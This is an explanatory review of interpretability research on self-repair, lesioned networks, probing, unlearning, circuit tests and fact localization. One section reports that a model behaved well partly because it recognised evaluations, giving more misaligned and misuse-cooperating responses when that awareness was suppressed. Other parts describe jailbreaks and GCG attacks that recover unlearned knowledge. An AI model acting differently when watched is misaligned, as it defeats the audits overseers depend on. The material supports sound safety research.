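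In a further comparison, they kept the number of parameters fixed and divided each layer into 6 or 24 heads. Substitutability was higher with 24 heads (0.258 against 0.201), while validation loss was slightly worse (3.578 against 3.571). The difference in loss is tiny, and the number of heads may affect loss in other ways. Still, the result gives no sign that training favors substitutability. It fits better with the explanation that heads overlap because a layer has more heads than distinct functions.

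### Damage that does occur in use

Deployed models never undergo ablation, but they do receive misspelled, incomplete and garbled text. If self-repair also helped with damaged inputs, it would be useful in deployment. In the preprint *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied recovery from damaged inputs in small attention-only transformers they trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the earlier numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the next one correctly.

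The models often did, although they had been trained only on clean sequences. Accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised that level to 90% without a measurable loss on clean ones. Training with damage can therefore greatly increase tolerance of that damage, so dropout plausibly has some effect. But the first result shows that a good deal of tolerance arises without it.

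To find where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck patched clean activations into the corrupted run. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from patching the position that makes the prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks.

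Removing four, six or all eight heads from a single layer barely changed the small model's recovery, on average across the ten layers. No single layer's heads seem to be responsible for the recovery, although the average could hide one layer that matters. If removing one layer's heads lowered accuracy by 50 points and removing any other layer's heads had no effect, the average loss would be 5 points.

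Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A sequence that rises by two each time shows the rule at every step, so the model can recover from corrupted numbers by using the intact ones. After an ablation, the prompt is intact but part of the computation is missing. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that the same components respond in both cases, or that training on corrupted text also increases self-repair after ablation, and Garg and Beck tested neither possibility.

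### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train the same small language model several times from each of several seeds, changing only the dropout: none, standard, or whole-head. They would then remove the main heads for a task, freeze or remove the heads that respond to the removal, and measure takeover, reduced suppression and rescaling separately. In a second set of runs without dropout, they would occasionally disable a random head during training.

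| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Takeover increases with dropout, especially when whole heads drop out |
| Natural dropout | Takeover increases when training occasionally disables heads |
| Iterative inference | Takeover is similar in all runs and comes from heads that do the same job on other text |
| Calibration and normalisation | Reduced suppression and rescaling appear in all runs, with little takeover |

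More than one of these could hold, so the three responses need to be measured separately. An increase in the second set would show that natural dropout can work, but not that ordinary training breaks heads often enough for it to matter. Dropout also changes how well a model learns, so the comparison should use checkpoints with similar prediction loss.

McGrath and colleagues listed the cause of the Hydra effect as an open question in 2023, and no one seems to have published this comparison since. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the models that Chen, Li and colleagues trained from scratch had only 77 to 250 million parameters. GPT-2 small, where researchers first found backup heads, is also in that range.

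## Can a network fail a task and still hold part of what it needs?

Even if ablating head A takes the margin to 0 and the model stops answering "Rome", it may still hold information about the Colosseum that is too weak, or in the wrong form, to produce the answer. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that none of the function is left. Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago, in patients with brain damage and in the small networks they built to model those patients.

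### Relearning faster than learning

In 1986, Hinton and Sejnowski trained a small network to connect written words with arbitrary meanings and then damaged its connections. The network relearned the words faster than it had first learned them, an effect known as savings. It also improved on words left out of the retraining. Because the meanings were arbitrary, the network could not have worked out these words from the retrained ones, so the improvement had to come from what had survived the damage.

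Stone and Jupp prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery follows from storing associations in distributed form, where each association depends on many weights and each weight serves many associations. A hypothetical network with two weights shows how this works. Its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight, and it has learned to output 4 for both (1, 1) and (1, 0). Damage then halves the first weight, and a researcher retrains the network only on (1, 1). Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until the output is 4.

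| Network | Weights | First association (target 4) | Second association (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Damaged | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Damaged, retrained on the first | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| New, trained on the first | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The second association recovers from 2 to 3 without being retrained, because both associations rely on the damaged weight. But a new network, which starts with both weights at 0, also improves on the second association because the two inputs overlap. It goes from 0 to 2, a larger improvement than the damaged network's. The evidence that something survived is that the damaged network's final output is 3 and the new network's is 2, which a researcher couldn't know from measuring only the damaged network.

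A lesion can also have the opposite effect. If the damage had lowered the second weight to −2 instead, the second association would have stayed intact at 4, and retraining on the first would have pushed it to 5. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that when a damaged network that maps spelling to meaning was retrained, both relearning and its spread to other items varied considerably with where the lesion was.

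### Knowing the category but not the word

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, also studied a network that maps spelling to meaning. The network settles over several steps into an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that represents one word's meaning. They damaged it by cutting connections, removing units or adding noise to activations. The damaged network sometimes settled into the meaning of a related word, much as patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, may read "river" as "ocean". After severe damage, it could no longer reach the exact meaning, but its output was still good enough to pick the right category from a set of options.

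A damaged network can fail to identify a word but still identify its category, even without a separate system for categories, because choosing a category takes less information. With 40 words in five equal categories, identifying the word takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, while identifying the category takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A lesion that leaves 3 bits could therefore leave the network able to identify the category but not the word.

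In some networks, the abilities that survive depend on how the network was damaged. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, found equivalent deficits whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise to the weights. They thought this was because each kind of damage distorts the network's attractors and can send a word to a neighbouring meaning. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that the kind of damage did matter in one replication of a model of knowledge about objects. Cutting connections impaired all naming, while adding noise to the weights harmed the naming of animals more than that of artefacts. With a different set of training items, cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more. They traced the differences to the statistics of the training items, such as how many features the items in each group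 had.

Guest and colleagues also stress that most lesions are random, so two lesions of the same size can damage different parts of a network. An ability may survive in one damaged copy by chance, so researchers have to lesion the network many times at each level of damage and average the results.

### Recognition without naming

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, but some still respond to them on indirect tests. Psychologists call this covert recognition. In the most common test, which uses relearning, some patients learn the correct names of people they used to know more easily than incorrect names for the same faces. One explanation is that their face recognition works normally but is disconnected from awareness. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* points out that damage to face recognition itself could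 produce the same result.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, showed that this second explanation can work. They trained a simple network to connect faces with names and with knowledge about people. The network had no second recognition system and no component for awareness. They then lesioned the parts that handle visual input. The damaged network was poor at naming faces but showed covert recognition on three quite different tasks. It relearned correct names faster than incorrect ones, it processed familiar faces faster than unfamiliar ones, and presenting a face helped it classify a related person's name, an effect called priming.

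The indirect tests may simply be more sensitive. Suppose a damaged network has to choose the right name for a face from 100 names. The evidence for the right name is on average 0.3 higher than the evidence for each of the others, and the evidence for each name varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The network then chooses the right name only about 2% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing, so it seems unable to name faces. With only two names to choose from, it is right about 58% of the time. If a priming test averages the evidence for the right name over 400 trials, the standard error is 0.05 and the effect of 0.3 is six standard errors from zero, so the test clearly detects the weak signal that was hard to see in the 100-name test.

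A model with a partly disconnected system can also explain the findings. In the model from Burton, Young and colleagues' *Understanding covert recognition* (1991), each unit stands for one thing, such as a known person. When they changed a single set of connections, the model reproduced the priming and interference effects previously found in a patient known as PH. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) objected that the lesioned network of Farah and colleagues could simulate only the data it was built for, while their own model usually handled new tests. In Burton and Young's *Simulation and explanation*, a reply to O'Reilly and Farah, the two sides still disagreed about what a model needs to explain and how important distributed representations are.

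Some evidence from patients favours the damaged-network account. Their covert recognition tends to be stronger when their overt sense of familiarity is stronger, as one would expect if both come from the same weakened system. The lesioned network shows only that covert recognition doesn't require a separate intact system, not how the patients' brains produce it.

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah also questioned a more general assumption in her field, that the undamaged parts of a brain go on working as they did before the damage. She called this the locality assumption. Self-repair in language models violates the same assumption.

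### Erasing what a classifier can read

In language models, researchers can look for remaining information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The information may still be present even if a linear probe can no longer read the property after an intervention.

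Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this idea to test what a model relies on. The researcher trains a linear probe to read a property, such as each word's part of speech, then removes the probe's direction from the activations. The researcher repeats this with new probes on the remaining activations until linear probes can no longer read the property. The model then completes its run on the altered activations, and the researcher compares the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

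LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces this repeated search with one calculation. It changes the activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance, while making the average activation the same for every class. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under the usual losses for training classifiers.

Equal averages don't mean that the information is gone. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, x and y, and that all four of these points are equally common:

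| Class | Points | Average | x · y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Q | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

A linear probe gives each point (x, y) the score ax + by + c. Class P contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which score c + (a + b) and c − (a + b). Class Q contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which score c + (a − b) and c − (a − b). Both classes therefore have an average score of c. The usual losses are convex, so the average loss on two scores is never lower than the loss on their average. Setting a and b to zero, which gives every point the score c, is therefore at least as good as any other choice of a and b. However, the product xy identifies the class of every point, since it is 1 in class P and −1 in class Q.

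The guarantee also applies only to a probe's loss, not its accuracy. A probe that assigns a point to P only if x + y is above 1 gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. The probe's loss is still no better than the constant guess's, because the margins by which it is right and wrong balance out.

A later layer could easily use the remaining information. The absolute value of x + y is 2 for both points in P and 0 for both points in Q. Two neurons can compute it, one that outputs x + y when the sum is positive and one that outputs −x − y when the sum is negative. Hiding a class from linear probes therefore doesn't erase it from the network. Later attention heads can also bring the information back from other tokens, another case of an open path.

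A probe can read information that the network does not use. Suppose an early layer encodes the landmark's country along some direction, and no later component responds to that direction. A probe could read the country perfectly, but erasing it would not change the output. Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much removing that property harmed the model's predictions. A successful probe after an ablation therefore shows that some information remains, but a researcher still has to intervene on that information to show that the network uses it.

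### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. In practice, it matters whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the neurons most closely associated with a concept and then retrained the models. Performance returned quickly, and neurons that had responded to similar concepts took on the pruned one. This shows that pruning gives little lasting protection. It is less clear how much of the concept survived the pruning, since the models could have learned it again during retraining.

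Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids reteaching. They start with a strict definition. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U the unlearning process, then removal is complete only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model's weights after complete unlearning should not be predictably different.

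Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it indirectly:

1. They collect facts that a person could not guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They unlearn all of these facts.
3. They retrain the model on 628 of them.
4. They test it on 157 others, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

If retraining on the 628 facts restores the other facts, the model must have kept them, because the 628 don't contain them. The same reasoning applies to Hinton and Sejnowski's experiment with the omitted words.

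Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and well on other text. RMU disrupts the activations in certain layers when a prompt concerns the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the result by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

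For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning did little harm to other knowledge. Even when RMU was applied so aggressively that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to forget.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 52.8%, a recovery rate of 88%. Counting only the points above 25%, the unlearned model has recovered 27.8 of 35, or about 79%. The correction makes the result somewhat less extreme but does not change the conclusion.

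Accuracy from guessing matters more when recovery rates are low. Deeb and Roger also taught the model randomly generated birth years and then tried to remove them with three methods. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two. If the original model scored close to 100%, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 35%, which is not far from guessing. Those two methods may have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of these invented facts.

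Deeb and Roger note that linear probes recover little of the forbidden information from RMU models, which had suggested that RMU was effective. Yet people could still extract the information with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A probe reads the activations on a particular prompt, and knowledge stored in the weights may not appear in those activations until something elicits it.

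### The network that never knew

A test of hidden knowledge needs to be calibrated at both ends, one of which is a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birth years, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but this figure is inflated because it is the best result from several learning rates and training lengths. The retraining therefore taught the model little or nothing about the remaining people.

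At the other extreme, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still had the knowledge but didn't express it. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, which preserved what they had learned, and trained only the second half to unlearn the years. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of the years brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge of this kind.

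The test could still miss knowledge hidden in other ways. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might not expose the rest. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because a skill can't be divided into parts that give no information about one another.

Many studies use relearning speed instead, but Deeb and Roger object that it usually has no baseline. If a model regains a set of facts in 100 training steps, that could be fast or slow. The obvious baseline is a network that never had the knowledge, trained on the same facts in the same way. This baseline may not be enough, because some unlearning methods deliberately make a model harder to train. Researchers can separate the effect of retained knowledge from that of resistance to training by also timing how quickly each network learns comparable facts that are new to all of them.

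| Network | Steps to learn the removed facts | Steps to learn new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the facts | 400 | 400 |
| Facts removed | 400 | 400 |
| Facts hidden | 100 | 400 |
| Facts hidden, training made harder | 400 | 1,600 |

Without the last column, the network in the bottom row would look as if it had lost the facts. The prosopagnosia test has a similar control, because the patient learns both correct and incorrect names. A network can also appear to resist training only because of the training settings used. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

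Researchers can easily obtain a suitable baseline network for invented facts, but for real facts they would have to repeat the original training without the relevant text, which is very hard. However, two of the three methods removed invented facts much more successfully than real ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easier to reverse. The best-controlled experiments may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for the knowledge developers want to remove.

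*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) extended these attacks to image classifiers that are supposed to forget a class, such as one person's face. After unlearning, images of that class can still form a cluster in the network's features, the activations that feed its output layer. The attack constructs new output weights for the class from a few example images and blends these with the existing weights. It restored forgotten classes after several unlearning methods, including cases where ordinary relearning attacks had failed.

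The cluster shows that the features still distinguish the class, but they may not retain anything the network learned from it. Features learned from thousands of other faces may separate a new face just as well. A researcher could test this by applying the same attack to a classifier never trained on that person and comparing the accuracy.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) treats relearning as a standard check on whether a model has really stopped producing toxic text. It uses two kinds of retraining data, a small amount of the removed material and largely unrelated text. Earlier studies had found that either could easily reverse unlearning. Recovery after retraining on unrelated text is better evidence of hidden ability because that text can't teach the model much of what was removed.

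The same preprint describes how an attack can fail even when the knowledge it targets has not been removed. GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply, had seemed ineffective against RMU and similar methods. The standard version looks for a string that makes the model begin with a fixed agreeable phrase, while an enhanced version looks for one that makes the unlearned model imitate a reference model. The standard version's failure was therefore weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed, although success with the enhanced version is harder to interpret because the reference model helps choose the string.

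### Suppressing a representation in an audit

Developers have begun to use similar interventions when testing models before release. They are concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, developers can learn little from the result about how it will behave after release.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. The model's activations therefore contain the distinction, but probes alone don't show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

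Suppressing the representation is a more direct test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the model's safety evaluations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model showed more evaluation awareness as its later training progressed, and that evaluation-related features, identified with sparse autoencoders, became more active. They weakened these features by steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations during a run. They also steered along directions obtained by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

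*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, puts the rate of misaligned behaviour at 0% before the model's representation of being tested was suppressed and 8% after. It calls the second figure more realistic and concludes that the model had been behaving well to pass the audit. If the figures are right, the first result did overstate how robust the good behaviour was. But 92% of responses were still acceptable after the suppression, which has at least two possible explanations. Most of the good behaviour may not depend on recognising the test, or the suppression may have been incomplete. The steering made the model mention a test less often, but a model can represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it.

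The increase to 8% is also ambiguous, because general disruption may account for part of it. Steering equally strongly along random directions would test for this. Even a clear difference from random directions would leave some doubt, because a feature that responds to tests may also respond to danger or to ethical questions. Suppressing it could then remove part of what makes the model refuse.

Anthropic apparently used a similar approach for a later model, Claude Mythos. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an outside commentary, reports that the company looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's activations as well as its text. Suppressing the related directions again increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model.

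Deeb and Roger had a model that was known to contain hidden knowledge. These audits have no equivalent, because nobody knows in advance how Claude would behave if it were certain that a situation was real. Hua describes a project that could help, in which he and his collaborators trained models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers know which behaviour a successful suppression should reveal in such a model, so they can measure how much of it the method misses.

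## How well does removal show where a function is located?

Researchers often ablate components to find out where in a network a function is located. If removing head A abolishes the answer "Rome", this shows that the answer depends on head A, but not that the model works out the Colosseum's location there. The head might instead do something that every answer requires, such as keeping the inputs of later layers in their usual range. If part of the answer survives the removal, the function may also have a second location that the experiment missed.

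### What each test can establish

A claim about where a function is located can involve five properties of a set of components. A positive result for each property supports a different conclusion, and residual function weakens each conclusion differently.

| Property | Usual test | A positive result supports | Problem from residual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the set | The intact network depends on the set | A backup can hide the dependence |
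| Sufficiency | Ablate everything else, or patch the set's normal output into an altered prompt | The set can produce the behaviour in this setting | Other sets may be sufficient too |
| Completeness | Ablate the same parts in the circuit and in the full network | The circuit includes the alternatives that the network uses | Dormant backups are easy to leave out |
| Consistency | Compare the top-ranked components across prompts | The same parts matter on most prompts | Prompts may use different redundant routes |
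| Specificity | Ablate the set and test other tasks | The set matters more for this task | Another task may simply have a better backup |

Suppose that removing head A lowers accuracy on questions about capital cities by 40 points and has no effect on questions about rivers. Head A may contribute equally to both tasks in the intact network, with a backup that covers only the questions about rivers. The difference between the two results reflects what the rest of the network can replace as well as what head A does.

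Ablation tests necessity and specificity most directly. Patching can test sufficiency as well, but only for information that differs between the two prompts. Gradient attribution can't establish any of the five properties on its own. It estimates the effect of patching a component as

score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the component's normal activation, a′ is its activation on an altered prompt, and L is the metric. One backward pass through the network scores every component, so researchers can afford to rank components on thousands of prompts and check whether the same ones recur.

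Li and Janson object that gradients describe only very small changes, which can hide a head's effect even when there is no OR gate. For example, suppose a later component adds 4.0 to the margin whenever head A's signal is at least 1, and proportionally less for weaker signals. If the signal is normally 3, a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the score are 0, although removing the signal would lower the margin by 4.0. EAP-IG, the variant that averages gradients between the two prompts, gives a better estimate. If the signal rises evenly from 0 to 3, the slopes at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.6, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives an estimated effect of 4.8. This is close enough to identify the head as a candidate, but an ablation still has to confirm it.

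### Circuits that recur on every task

Most circuit studies test necessity and sufficiency. Li and Subramani also tested consistency and specificity, on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

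For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They did this with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses different rules for passing gradients back through the network. They then repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For each circuit, they calculated its necessity (the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a matched random set, as a fraction of intact accuracy) and two further quantities:

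reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss on the same task from removing the other five circuits

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
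| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit harmed performance on that task only slightly more than removing a different task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but the neurons that mattered changed from one example to the next.

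The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. With 100 components in each circuit, an index of 0.23 means about 37 are shared.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the average example's EAP-IG circuit contained 42 heads and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. This creates two problems for the ablation results. A random set drawn from outside the addition circuit contains no MLP blocks, so the measured necessity probably includes damage that removing MLP blocks would do to any task. The specificity gap doesn't depend on the random set, but it can have a floor effect. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero, even if each circuit also contains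 components that only its own task needs.

A finer comparison suggests that the lack of specificity is mostly real. Li and Subramani considered only components that appeared in every example's circuit, split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and removed each part separately. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more.

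Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that all of these tasks depend on. Of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, and two attended to the relevant words whatever the task. Addition depends on such components the way a radio depends on its power supply, so removing them gives little evidence of where the model adds numbers.

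A function can also appear to survive removal because the components that perform it differ between examples. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the names task left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between examples. The second removal also took out at least four times as many features, so some of the drop may be general damage. Still, the function probably survived the first removal because the features that perform it were not removed, rather than because the model has a powerful backup.

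The models were fairly small, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer. Larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### How much a circuit explains depends on the test

Sufficiency tests have their own difficulties. Researchers usually ablate everything outside a circuit and report its faithfulness, the margin that remains as a percentage of the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that go into such a test:

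- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. The fifth and sixth choices matter because two tests that sound equivalent can let the signal take different paths. Ablating everything outside the circuit forces the normal signal to travel through the circuit, whereas restoring the circuit's components in a run on an altered prompt lets the signal leave the circuit and return through other connections.

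The original study of the names task in GPT-2 small reported a faithfulness of 87%. It replaced whole components with their average values, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which matches the published description of the circuit more closely, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, as did using resampled values instead of averages. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit leaves out components that normally weaken this preference.

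The order of the arithmetic also affects the score, as it does for the fraction repaired. Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the margins and then dividing gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. The first method, which the original study used, doesn't show that the circuit was too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

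Later work found the same instability. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports on circuits for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word. The circuit in Pythia-70M had 3.48 times the full model's margin on one type of sentence, while a circuit in a Gemma model had only 0.07 times the full model's margin on another type. Adding more features brought these ratios closer to 1, though not steadily.

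Even a score of exactly 100% wouldn't show that a circuit is complete, because it may contain only one branch of an OR gate.

### Tests on networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Researchers tested three automatic search methods on two Tracr models, and none of the methods fully recovered the circuits the researchers considered correct.

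Miller and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between ablation methods. One of the models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires an attention head to use the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this position information, so the connection that carries it counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with one from another input that has the same positions, so the information is preserved and the replacement makes no difference. The earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but their search methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling too, and made all three methods search for connections instead of whole components, every method recovered both circuits perfectly.

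This is encouraging for the search methods, but it also shows that the circuit for a task is not defined until a researcher chooses a type of ablation. On the names task, for instance, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name.

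Compiled weights look very different from those of ordinary models. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, instead uses transformers trained to implement a known circuit. The training procedure changes components in the circuit and requires the output to change as the known algorithm predicts. It also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, but the training objective penalizes any backup that repairs the output after a component in the circuit is changed. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail in a network with self-repair.

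The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, compares methods mainly on ordinary language models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. For locating a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer, a supervised search for directions in activation space did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Most models in MIB have no known circuit, so it scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Its rankings are useful for choosing a method, but they have the same dependence on the ablation that Miller and colleagues described.

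### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers sometimes check whether they have found the right location by editing the network there. If early MLP layers store the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, changing those layers' weights should be the best way to make the model answer "Paris". Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023).

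They located each fact by causal tracing, the method described earlier of adding noise to the subject and then restoring normal outputs. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back. They then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that makes a small change to an MLP layer's weights to insert a new answer, and measured success by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

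where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect explains part of this result. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing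 layers instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

Information about a fact may build up over many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the edited weights is enough to change the answer, but not that those weights held the original fact. Causal tracing measures where a run carries the information, not where an edit would best change it, so a mismatch between the two locations doesn't show that tracing is wrong.

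### Patching that creates the effect it measures

A direction in activation space can also seem to hold information that the model doesn't use there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) shows how this happens when a researcher patches part of a component's activation. The patched direction combines two others. One is disconnected, meaning its value differs between the two prompts but no later component uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts.

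In the Colosseum example, suppose an MLP layer's activation has one coordinate of each kind. The activation is (5, 0) on the Colosseum prompt and (−5, 0) on the Louvre prompt. The rest of the network gives "Rome" a margin of 4.0, and later layers add the dormant coordinate to that margin. A researcher patches only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's projection on v is 5/√2 for the Colosseum prompt and −5/√2 for the Louvre prompt, so the patch adds (−10/√2) · v, which is (−5, −5).

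| Run on the Colosseum prompt | Disconnected | Dormant | Margin for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Whole layer patched from the Louvre prompt | −5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Only the diagonal patched | 0 | −5 | −1.0 |

Patching the whole layer has no effect, and neither does patching either coordinate alone. The diagonal patch makes the model answer "Paris" by using a difference along the disconnected direction to push the dormant direction to a value it has on neither prompt. The answer therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found where the layer stores the landmark.

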